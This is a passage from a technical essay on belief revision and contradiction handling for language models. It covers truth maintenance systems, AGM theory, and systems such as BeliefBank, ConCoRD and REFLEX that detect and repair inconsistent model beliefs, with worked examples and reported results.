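The conclusion still holds for anyone who assumes C. The system doesn't have to decide whether A or B is false, and it keeps whatever follows from either one alone. If the company cancels the upgrade, $\{C\}$ becomes a nogood as well. The label is then empty, which means the conclusion holds in no consistent environment.

When a conclusion follows from several nodes, the system takes one environment from each of their labels and joins them, in every possible combination. In one of de Kleer's examples, the equation $x+y=1$ has the label $\{\{A,B\},\{B,C,D\}\}$ and $x=1$ has the label $\{\{A,C\},\{D,E\}\}$, where the letters now stand for arbitrary assumptions. The set $\{A,B,E\}$ is a nogood. The system finds the label of $y=0$, which follows from the two equations, like this:

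| Environments joined | Result | In the label of $y=0$? |
|---|---|---|
| $\{A,B\}$ and $\{A,C\}$ | $\{A,B,C\}$ | Yes |
| $\{A,B\}$ and $\{D,E\}$ | $\{A,B,D,E\}$ | No, it contains the nogood $\{A,B,E\}$ |
| $\{B,C,D\}$ and $\{A,C\}$ | $\{A,B,C,D\}$ | No, $\{A,B,C\}$ is enough |
| $\{B,C,D\}$ and $\{D,E\}$ | $\{B,C,D,E\}$ | Yes |

Circular support needs no special treatment under this scheme. If two nodes support only each other, neither receives an environment, so both labels stay empty.

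The computational load comes from the number of possible environments, which is $2^n$ for $n$ assumptions. With 20 assumptions, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. A nogood such as $\{A,B\}$ rules out the quarter of these that contain both A and B. The system never writes out the full list, and de Kleer considered it practical even for 1,000 assumptions, because problems that force it to consider every environment are hard to construct. Labels can still grow steeply as problems become more complex. With 20 assumptions, the longest possible label has 184,756 environments, one for each way of choosing ten assumptions out of the 20.

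Withdrawing a justification can also require a lot of computation. If the justification helped to establish a nogood, the system has to restore the environments that the nogood removed, which can affect every label. De Kleer recommends adding a separate assumption to each justification that might later be withdrawn. To withdraw the justification, the problem solver marks that assumption as contradictory, and the ordinary procedure for nogoods removes every environment that contains it.

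De Kleer did not think his system suited every task. It is designed to find all the solutions to a problem, so a program that needs only one has to do extra work to stop it from finding the others. Having several explanations is useful in diagnosis, but a programmer eventually has to choose one design to deploy.

### The AGM theory

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed the theory known by their initials, AGM. It states conditions that a rational change of belief should meet, but does not specify how a program might carry out the change. The theory represents a state of belief as a set of sentences $K$ that contains all its logical consequences. One objection is that nobody believes every consequence of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's reply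 that $K$ contains what someone is committed to believing rather than what they do believe. Hamblin drew a similar distinction between commitment and belief.

If $\mathrm{Cn}(X)$ stands for all the logical consequences of $X$, the theory has three operations:

- Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing, so $K+p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$.
- Contraction, written $K \div p$, removes $p$ and enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
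- Revision, written $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Logic alone doesn't determine the result of a contraction. Let $s$ be "the library is safe" and $d$ "the threads can share one copy", and suppose someone believes just $s$ and $s \rightarrow d$, which together imply $d$. To stop believing $d$, they have to give up one of the two sentences, and it could be either. Alchourrón and colleagues' partial meet contraction starts from all the largest subsets that don't imply the unwanted sentence, here $\{s\}$ and $\{s \rightarrow d\}$. It selects the best of these subsets and keeps only the sentences they share. If the two subsets are equally good, it keeps neither sentence.

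Alchourrón and colleagues showed that, for a set containing all its consequences, partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six postulates:

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \div p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p)$ | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | $p \notin K \div p$, unless $p$ is a logical truth | The sentence really goes |
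| Inclusion | $K \div p \subseteq K$ | Contraction adds nothing |
| Vacuity | If $p \notin K$, then $K \div p = K$ | Removing an absent sentence changes nothing |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K \div p = K \div q$ | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | $K \subseteq (K \div p)+p$ | Putting $p$ back restores everything |

Revision then follows from the other two operations through the Levi identity:

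$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

On Friday, $K$ contains $s$ and the new sentence is $\neg s$. The identity contracts $K$ by $s$ before adding $\neg s$. If $\neg s$ were added first, $K$ would contain a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic. $K$ would then contain every sentence in the language, and we could no longer tell which beliefs it held before.

Revision defined this way always accepts the new sentence. In a ledger that worked this way, Friday's answer would override Monday's just because it came later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several later models that can reject an input. In screened revision, the program rejects any sentence that conflicts with a protected set of core beliefs. Credibility-limited revision accepts a sentence only if it belongs to a set judged credible. LEDGER's dispute rule has much the same purpose as these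 models.

### Entrenchment

Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a ranking called epistemic entrenchment should decide what goes. The more useful a belief is for inquiry or decisions, the more entrenched it is, and the more reluctantly a person should give it up. A law of nature, for example, would normally outrank a report of a single observation. If $p < q$ means that $q$ is more entrenched than $p$, and $p$ is not a logical truth, then

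$$q \in K \div p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in K \text{ and } p < (p \lor q).$$

Roughly, a person who gives up $p$ keeps $q$ if they held "$p$ or $q$" more firmly than $p$ itself, and so would still believe $q$ on learning that $p$ is false.

In this ranking, if $p$ implies $q$, then $p$ can't be more entrenched than $q$, because anyone who gives up $q$ has to give up $p$ too. "The library is safe on every operating system" can therefore rank no higher than "the library is safe on Linux". A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.

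The theory offers little guidance on where a ranking should come from. Almeida and Casals (2026) name this as one of the main obstacles to building working systems in *From Doyle to AGM*, since a developer has to obtain the preferences from users, data or experts. Few subjects offer enough information to rank every possible sentence against every other. LEDGER's trust levels can be seen as a very coarse substitute, since they rank only the sources of statements.

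Computation is another obstacle. Almeida and Casals point out that AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate it. An approximation may violate the postulates that made the theory attractive. They argue that the older programs, whose designers had to make them run, may still contain useful ideas for implementation.

### The dispute over recovery

The recovery postulate is meant to prevent needless loss of beliefs. If a person stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there, she should end up with the beliefs she started with. This seems right in many cases.

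The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the recovery postulate. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Recovery would require him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for either was the novel.

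This happens because $K$ contains every consequence of his old beliefs, including trivial ones. He believed that Cleopatra had a son, so he was also committed to "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". That conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so a contraction that discards as little as possible keeps it. When he again comes to believe that she had a child, the conditional lets him infer that she had a son, and a similar one lets him infer that she had a daughter.

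Repairing the theory has proved difficult. One proposal, core-retainment, would let a contraction remove a belief only if that belief contributed to the unwanted conclusion. On a set containing all its consequences, this condition implies recovery, although it looks weaker. Another operation, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery, but given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them removes the other. A scholar who stopped believing that her car was in front of the house might also have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.

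Recovery does not hold if the program stores only independently held beliefs, called a belief base, and derives their consequences when needed. In the Cleopatra case, the base would contain the two statements from the novel but not the trivial conditionals, so nothing would remain to restore the statements once the reader had removed both.

A belief base can also distinguish states that give the same answers to every query. The bases $\{s, d\}$ and $\{s, s \rightarrow d\}$ have exactly the same consequences, but they change differently when the program learns $\neg s$. The first still contains $d$, so Tuesday's design survives. The second loses the design, because $d$ was only a conclusion from $s$. A ledger therefore has to record whether each entry was asserted independently or derived from other entries.

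### Must a belief have a reason?

These technical choices reflect a philosophical disagreement about justification. On the foundations view, a rational person holds a derived belief only if a non-circular argument from basic beliefs supports it, and should drop the belief when the last such argument fails. On the coherence view, it doesn't matter how a belief arose as long as it fits the person's other beliefs, and a change should preserve as many of those as possible. Researchers have usually taken Doyle's system as an example of the foundations view and AGM as one of the coherence view.

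Doyle's system and AGM can give different results for the library. In Doyle's system, D goes out on Friday because its only reason has failed. AGM does not require this, because it treats $d$ like any other belief in $K$. Since $\neg s$ doesn't contradict $d$, $d$ stays if "$s$ or $d$" is more entrenched than $s$. The programmer would then still have a design for sharing a library she now believes is unsafe.

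In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors (2011) calls questions of this kind crucial to any attempt to make computers handle change. His 1990 case against the foundations view, as summarised by Doyle, was partly practical. He argued that keeping track of reasons is too burdensome, and that experiments show people rarely remember why they believe things. He also considered recorded reasons unnecessary, because an entrenchment ranking sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman added that the foundations view makes people give up too many beliefs.

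Doyle replied that the two approaches have more in common than their defenders suppose. His own program is also designed to change as few beliefs as possible, and when it sorts assumptions during backtracking, it in effect computes a kind of entrenchment ranking. He added that any ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much computation to update as the reasons themselves. Two years later, *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (del Val, 1994) showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, though this doesn't make them equally convenient to build or equally useful for explaining a belief to a user.

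It is also doubtful that AGM expresses the coherence view. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four claims commonly associated with that view are incompatible with representing beliefs as a set closed under logic. The problem again comes from treating trivial consequences as full beliefs. Someone who thinks that beliefs support one another does not mean that "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" helps to justify the belief that Paris is.

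The argument from human memory is weak for a ledger, since software can store a reason as easily as the claim it supports. But the stored reason can be wrong, and each of these systems relies on someone else to supply correct information.

### What these systems take for granted

Both truth maintenance systems start from clean propositions and compare them as symbols without interpreting them, so the problem solver has to recognise when two sentences make the same claim. De Kleer warns that his system loses many of its advantages if each derived statement gets a new node even when it repeats an old one. LEDGER had the same problem with "inventory" and "inventory-service". Natural language makes this harder, because "thread-safe" may mean slightly different things on Monday and on Friday. Identifying which statements should count as assumptions can also be difficult, and de Kleer leaves that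 to the problem solver or its designer.

The problem solver also has to report contradictions. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* gives the example of a node for $p$ and a node for not-$p$, which are unconnected in a system like Doyle's until someone adds a justification leading from both to a contradiction node. In the table above, the only thing that prevents S and U from both being in is that U is on the out-list of S. Doyle complains that many descriptions of his system wrongly claim that it maintains consistency. By itself, it only makes the labels match the recorded reasons. In 1980 he changed its name from truth maintenance to the more accurate reason maintenance.

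AGM works without anyone reporting contradictions, because its logic covers every consequence of every belief. But it requires a perfect reasoner and sentences in a formal language. A program that works with a model's prose has neither, so it can handle only the contradictions it finds.

Finally, all these systems rely on the recorded justifications being correct. Suppose the threads can share the library because the programmer put a lock around it, so that only one thread uses it at a time. If the ledger instead lists the library's own safety as the justification for the design, the system will withdraw a sound design after Friday's bug report. If the ledger is missing a real dependence, the system will keep an unsafe design. AGM has no explicit justifications, but a bad entrenchment ranking can cause the same errors.

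None of these systems checks whether a belief is true. A correct label shows only that a statement follows from what someone has entered. Even if the shared library corrupted data every night, S would stay labeled "in" until somebody noticed the damage and recorded it.

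## Finding conflicts and choosing which statement to give up

A ledger records a model's statements in ordinary prose, so the software has to find the contradictions itself. It then has to choose which statement to give up, and logic alone can't settle that choice. Much of the work on this choice for language models builds on BeliefBank, a 2021 system that weighted each of a model's answers and used a solver to decide which to change, keeping the total weight of the changed answers as low as possible.

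### Entailment classifiers and model judges

An entailment classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled. It estimates the probability that the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The order matters because "the library is safe on every operating system" implies "the library is safe on Linux" but not the reverse. If each sentence implies the other, the software can treat them as the same claim.

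A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to check whether statements conflict. It costs more to run than a classifier, but it can read a whole conversation and follow instructions about dates, versions and sources.

Both tools make mistakes when a sentence leaves out something its truth depends on, such as a time, a version or a condition.

| First statement | Second statement | How both could be true |
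|---|---|---|
| The service runs on PostgreSQL 14 | The service runs on PostgreSQL 16 | The team migrated between the two statements |
| The library is safe for concurrent use | The library is not safe for concurrent use | The statements are about different versions |
| The library is safe if each thread has its own copy | Threads must not share one copy of the library | The first statement never covered a shared copy |

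The first two pairs are worded like real contradictions, so a classifier can't distinguish them from real ones without the dates and version numbers.

Small changes in a qualifier also test model judges. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations, one of which had a single flaw in one turn. In one of the seven types of flaw, the assistant contradicts an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing the claim. A judge got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Weaker judges tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly. Such a judge is of little use to a ledger even when it picks the right conversation, because the software has to mark which entries conflict.

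### Contradictions with and without the conversation

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse a checker does when it can't read the original conversation. The VISTA system uses a language model to split each turn of a dialogue into single claims. It then compares each claim with a reference document, if there is one, and with a store of claims from earlier turns, which is much like a ledger. By default, the model doesn't see the earlier conversation when it makes the comparison.

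They tested VISTA on 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts one of their own earlier turns and 250 in which nobody does. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of reported contradictions that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real contradictions that the system reports:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Checking model | Stored claims only | Stored claims and conversation | Conversation without stored claims | Plain judge |
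|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 found 15 percent of the contradictory dialogues from the stored claims alone and 86 percent when it could also read the conversation. Lewis and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which one claim is that the assistant's brother lives out of town and another is that he lives in the city. On their own, the claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one. The default version may also have lost some of the claims it needed, because VISTA discards claims that it labels as lacking evidence, and these dialogues had no reference documents to support them.

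The stored claims helped the weaker models. DeepSeek V3 scored 50.0 with the conversation alone and 72.7 with the claims added, while GPT-5 gained only one point. A ledger should therefore link each entry to the turn it came from, so that the checker can read both.

Llama's score of 67.0 as a plain judge is barely better than flagging every dialogue as contradictory. That would score 66.7, because half of the dialogues contained a contradiction.

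An even split also makes the other scores look better than they would in practice. GPT-5's results as a plain judge imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the dialogues without a contradiction. If only 1 in 100 dialogues contained one, this judge would find about 9 of the 10 contradictions in 1,000 dialogues and raise about 79 false alarms, so roughly nine out of ten of its reports would be wrong.

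### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms become a much bigger problem when software compares every entry in a ledger with every other. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries, and 1,000 entries make

$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

pairs. If a classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 0.1 percent of compatible pairs, it will report about 500 contradictions in a ledger that has none. If the ledger has 20 real contradictions and the classifier finds them all, only about 1 report in 26 will be correct. The software can spread the work out by checking each entry as it arrives, but with 1,000 entries already stored, every new one will still cause one false alarm on average.

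The usual remedy is to make fewer comparisons. LEDGER compares only values in the same slot. Another system might compare each new entry with the ten closest in meaning, so 1,000 entries would require about 10,000 comparisons and produce about ten false alarms. Both methods miss contradictions between entries that are never compared, as happened when LEDGER filed "inventory" and "inventory-service" separately. Accepting a report only when the classifier's confidence is above a high threshold will also miss some real contradictions.

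Software can also leave the decision to a person. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a browser extension that shows Wikipedia readers possible contradictions. This works if readers see only a few doubtful sentences at a time, but few users of a ledger would sort through 500.

### Statements that conflict only together

Comparing pairs can't find every contradiction, however accurate the classifier is. Let A be "the library is safe for concurrent use" and B be "the threads can share one copy". Suppose the ledger contains "A", "if A then B" and "not B". Any two of these can be true together:

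- "A" and "if A then B" are both true if the library is safe and the threads can share a copy.
- "A" and "not B" are both true if the library is safe but the threads can't share a copy for some other reason, such as a licence.
- "If A then B" and "not B" are both true if the library is unsafe and the threads can't share a copy.

All three can't be true, because the first two imply B.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that such sets exist in many sizes. Its construction gives each of $N$ things one of $N-1$ labels and includes a separate statement for each pair that their labels differ. For example, suppose a company has three jobs and two servers, and its ledger records that jobs 1 and 2 run on different servers, as do jobs 2 and 3, and jobs 1 and 3. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't be, because there are only two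 servers.

Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem either. With ten jobs and nine servers, the ledger has 45 statements. If we remove any one of them, the two jobs it kept apart can share a server, and the other 44 statements can all be true. A program that worked up to checking every group of 44 statements would run out of time long before it got there, and would find no conflict even if it finished. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) gives the number of checks for groups of three as $N(N-1)(N-2)/6$, which is about 166 million for 1,000 entries.

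Checking the whole set at once is therefore better. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) treats this as a separate task and counts a set as inconsistent if any group of two or more statements in it is inconsistent. If the statements are in a formal language, a program called a solver can check them exactly. When the set is inconsistent, the solver can also return a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a group of statements that conflict, but where removing any one makes the rest consistent.

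In the library example, that subset is all three statements. Like de Kleer's nogoods, it locates the conflict without settling which statement is wrong.

### BeliefBank's weighted beliefs

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a persistent record to Macaw, a question-answering model, without changing its parameters. The software saved each answer, changed the ones that conflicted strongly with others, and could add earlier answers to the context of later questions.

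Each belief in the record has three parts, $(s_i, l_i, w_i)$. They are a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence, as in ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). A constraint connects two sentences:

$$(s_i.l_i \rightarrow s_j.l_j,\ w)$$

If sentence $s_i$ has label $l_i$, then sentence $s_j$ should have label $l_j$, and $w$ is the penalty if it doesn't. For example, if something is a dog, it should have a tail, with a penalty of 0.8.

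The researchers measured inconsistency as the share of applicable constraints that the beliefs violate:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of constraints whose condition is believed but whose conclusion is not}}{\text{number of constraints whose condition is believed}}$$

Consistency is $1-\tau$. A record could avoid many violations by marking every statement false, since most constraints apply only when a statement is true. To discourage this, the researchers added weaker constraints in the reverse direction, such as "if something has a tail, it is a dog or a cat or …".

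The software chooses which beliefs to change by solving a weighted MaxSAT problem. An ordinary satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of sentences meets every one of a set of conditions. Weighted MaxSAT is for cases where no assignment does. Each condition has a cost, and the solver looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost of unmet conditions. BeliefBank treats the model's original answers as conditions too, so it minimises

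$$\lambda \sum_{\text{changed beliefs}} w_i \;+ \sum_{\text{violated constraints}} w_c.$$

The first sum discourages changes to the model's answers, and the second discourages unresolved contradictions. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the researchers tuned it on separate data.

In one real case, Macaw said that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose the record contains "a pine is a tree" with weight 0.9, "a pine is a plant" with 0.8 and "a pine is a vertebrate" with 0.6. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is 1 and there are two constraints of weight 1, that trees are plants and that plants are not vertebrates. The solver has eight options:

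| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Cost of changed beliefs | Cost of violated constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 0.6 | 0 | **0.6** |
| True | True | True | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| False | True | False | 0.9 + 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| False | False | True | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 |
| True | False | True | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| False | True | True | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| False | False | False | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 | 0 | 2.3 |
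| True | False | False | 0.8 + 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 |

The cheapest option is to drop "vertebrate". The original beliefs violated one of the two applicable constraints, so $\tau$ falls from 0.5 to 0.

"Plant" is hard to give up partly because "tree" depends on it. If the weight of "plant" were 0.5 and the record did not contain "tree", the solver would drop "plant" and keep "vertebrate". With "tree" in the record, dropping "plant" would lose at least 1.4 in total weight, so the solver would drop "vertebrate" instead. Comparing only the two conflicting sentences would leave out the effect of "tree".

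The weights work much like an entrenchment ranking, but they come from the model's confidence, which can be misplaced. With weights of 0.4 for "tree", 0.4 for "plant" and 0.95 for "vertebrate", giving up the least total weight would mean dropping the two true beliefs and keeping the false one.

BeliefBank's other mechanism, feedback, adds three earlier beliefs about the same animal or plant to the model's context before each new question. For example, Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the context included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The researchers chose the three beliefs either at random or by using the constraints to find the ones a new answer would be most likely to contradict.

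### BeliefBank's results

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 true or false facts about 85 animals and plants. They gathered its rules of implication by hand from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and took the rules for mutually exclusive categories from existing classifications of nouns. This gave 2,612 constraints in all. The questions arrived in ten batches, and these are the scores after the last one:

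| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Feedback, random beliefs on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| Feedback, most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| Solver and most relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0% |

On-topic feedback raised accuracy by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. The researchers suggest that it may have helped the model focus or resolve an ambiguity, since "a swallow has wings" makes clear that the question is about the bird. But a random belief about swallows is unlikely to conflict with the model's next answer. When the researchers chose beliefs that were likely to conflict with it, consistency also rose.

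The solver's large gain came partly from the kind of mistakes Macaw made. Macaw answered yes to about 98 percent of the true facts, but only about 54 percent of its yes answers were correct. For example, it answered yes to the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about mutually exclusive categories remove this kind of error very effectively, but a model from 2026 would rarely make it.

The scoring also favored the solver, because the researchers labelled some facts by hand and then used the constraints to infer labels for others. Answers that obeyed the constraints were therefore more likely to match the labels. A ledger with less reliable constraints would probably gain less from a solver.

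In a brief extra test, a person corrected the wrong beliefs in the record, an average of six, after the first batch. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the corrected beliefs.

The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". The record contained beliefs such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", each linked by a constraint to weak evidence that a rat is a cat. Suppose that changing the answer carries a penalty of 0.9 for overriding the model and 1.0 for violating a constraint, a total of 1.9. If keeping the answer violates ten weak constraints of weight 0.2 each, its penalty is 2.0, so the solver changes the answer.

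It is a mistake to add up evidence as if every piece were independent. Having a tail and catching mice are both common among small predators, so the second adds less evidence once we know the first. A commitment ledger could easily have the same problem. If a model makes one wrong assumption about a library and repeats it in ten differently worded entries, a solver that counts them separately may overrule a correct entry that appears only once.

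### ConCoRD's estimated constraints

BeliefBank needs someone to write its constraints in advance, which is impractical for a ledger on any topic a user might raise. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, replaced them with the output of an entailment classifier. Their system, ConCoRD, takes several possible answers to each question and uses the classifier to estimate which answers to different questions imply or contradict one another. It then picks one answer per question to maximise

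$$\prod_{\text{chosen answers}} \frac{p}{1-p} \;\times \prod_{\text{violated relations}} (1-q),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for an answer and $q$ is the classifier's confidence in a relation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a MaxSAT solver can handle it.

In one of their examples, the model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose that for Afghanistan it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45, and for Georgia it gives Tbilisi 0.9. If the classifier is 90 percent confident that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both, choosing Tbilisi for both scores $1.22 \times 9 \times 0.1 = 1.1$. Choosing Kabul for Afghanistan and Tbilisi for Georgia scores $0.82 \times 9 = 7.4$. The second pair scores higher, so the model's confidence about Georgia leads to the correct answer for Afghanistan.

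On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0 percent. These scores are not comparable with BeliefBank's own, because the model started much higher even without ConCoRD. When ConCoRD used the hand-gathered constraints instead of the classifier, F1 reached only 86.2. Some of those constraints have exceptions. With the classifier, ConCoRD ignores any relation in which the classifier is not confident enough, so it may have been less likely to apply a general rule to an exception.

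Mitchell and colleagues also had to correct a bias in the logic. Suppose a belief implies ten other statements, of which the model accepts nine and rejects one. The rejected statement counts against the belief, but the nine accepted ones don't count in its favor, because a rule of the form "if A then B" can't be violated when A is false. A belief with more consequences therefore has more chances of being rejected because the model is wrong about one of them. To offset this, they gave extra credit when a belief and its consequence are both true, which consistently improved the results.

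The best classifier varied by task, so a developer would have to test several. ConCoRD also compares statements only in pairs. It can represent that "a pine is a tree" contradicts "a pine is an animal", but not that two statements together imply a third.

### REFLEX's self-generated rules

The BeliefBank team and two other researchers addressed this limit two years later. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, introduced REFLEX, which gets both the beliefs and the rules from the model. In one example, the question is whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. Asked separately, the model said yes to both and was more confident about spiders. REFLEX then works as follows:

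1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. It asks the model for statements that together imply the answer. For giraffes, the model gives "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
3. It asks the model whether it accepts each of those statements, and whether they really imply the answer.
4. It adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true.
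5. It repeats the process for the new statements, up to a fixed depth, and passes everything to a MaxSAT solver.

In this example, the model accepted both "spiders give live birth" and "spiders do not give live birth". Exactly one should be true, so the solver changed the first to false, which left giraffes as the answer. On average, the process produced more than 350 nodes per question.

On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88 percent to about 96 percent. Accuracy changed by at most one point, and on one set it fell slightly. The rules about negation contributed most. On one set, removing them lowered consistency from 96.1 to 90.4 percent, while removing the model's own if-then rules lowered it only to 93.8 percent.

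BeliefBank and ConCoRD improved accuracy as well as consistency, and a likely reason is that their constraints brought in outside knowledge. People selected BeliefBank's constraints, and ConCoRD's classifier learned from human labels, whereas REFLEX could only compare the model's beliefs with each other. This comparison is only suggestive, because the three studies used different questions and REFLEX used a different model.

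Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 percent, the model had not produced a rule it needed. In a similar share, a confident false belief survived and sometimes overturned a true one. For example, the model correctly labeled as false the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it also labeled as true the statements that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer.

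Quantifiers caused errors too. The model combined "some animals catch their prey with trickery" with "a spider is a kind of animal" and inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery. In a question about which reservoir could always provide fresh water, it took "always" literally and rejected the expected answer, mountain glaciers, because glaciers melt. The same qualifiers mislead classifiers, but here the error can spread because the solver may change other beliefs to fit a bad rule.

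REFLEX builds a new set of beliefs for every question and doesn't keep it. The researchers proposed a persistent version as future work.

### Exact checks and the order of retraction

Work from 2026 has largely returned to formal logic, using a language model to translate statements into it. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models short case files, such as a schedule or a set of access rules, and asked several related questions about each. The model had to say whether a statement followed from the file, conflicted with it or was undetermined. In one file, a model said that two meetings could overlap, then later said that the room's capacity was respected, even though overlapping meetings would exceed it.

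After each answer, the model translates what it has committed itself to into a logical formula $\psi_t$. A solver then checks whether all the commitments can be true together with the case file $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \phi(\mathcal{P}) \wedge \psi_1 \wedge \psi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_t$$

If they can't, the solver returns a group of conflicting commitments, and the model proposes a repair. Among the repairs that remove the conflict, the software chooses the one that retracts the fewest earlier commitments. If there is a tie, it prefers to leave the current answer unchanged, and after that it prefers the simplest formula. These were the results for DeepSeek-R1:

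| Method | Correct answers | Sets of answers without a contradiction | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check only | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting gave the most correct answers but left contradictions in more than a third of the sets, because it settles each question separately. The solver that guided the repairs also did the scoring, so the 94 percent is weaker evidence than accuracy. Repair was only one point more accurate than step-by-step reasoning. The share of "undetermined" answers hardly changed, so the model did not avoid contradictions simply by giving that answer more often.

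The solver is exact, but some of the translations it receives contain errors. Salla and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that between 91 and 95 percent of the formulas in each subject area correctly expressed the model's answer. The errors came mainly from complicated premises and from answers that took several steps of reasoning. Everyday conversation is less orderly than a case file, so the error rate for a general-purpose ledger would probably be higher.

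Choosing the repair with the fewest earlier retractions favors whatever the model said first. In the library example, the software would keep Monday's claim that the library is safe and change Friday's answer to "undetermined". AGM revision would accept Friday's answer because it is newer. BeliefBank's solver would keep whichever answer had more weight, and LEDGER's write rules would confirm neither, since both came from the model. None of these policies involves checking whether the library is safe. When a mistake would be serious, the software could respond to the conflict by running a test or asking the programmer, and leave both entries in doubt until it has a result.

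### Answers that break a consistent ledger

A ledger can be free of contradictions while the model's answers violate it. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, tested for both problems with 816 puzzles about logic, schedules and seating. Each puzzle ran for four to ten turns. Every turn added one to three constraints, such as Bob being unavailable on Tuesday, and the model had to give a complete solution. Software kept a ledger of the constraints, and a solver checked whether the ledger was consistent and whether the solution obeyed it.

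In the repair condition, the model could retry up to twice. If the ledger was contradictory, the software showed the model a minimal unsatisfiable subset. If the ledger was consistent but the solution conflicted with it, the software reported only that there was a conflict. The table shows the share of turns with a correct solution.

| Model | No ledger | Ledger in context | Ledger, checks and repair |
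|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% |

Adding the ledger to the context lowered the scores of two of the four models. Kawada suggests that the ledger took up context space the smallest model needed for reasoning, and that the largest model could already track the constraints without it. Checks and repair helped every model, although some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

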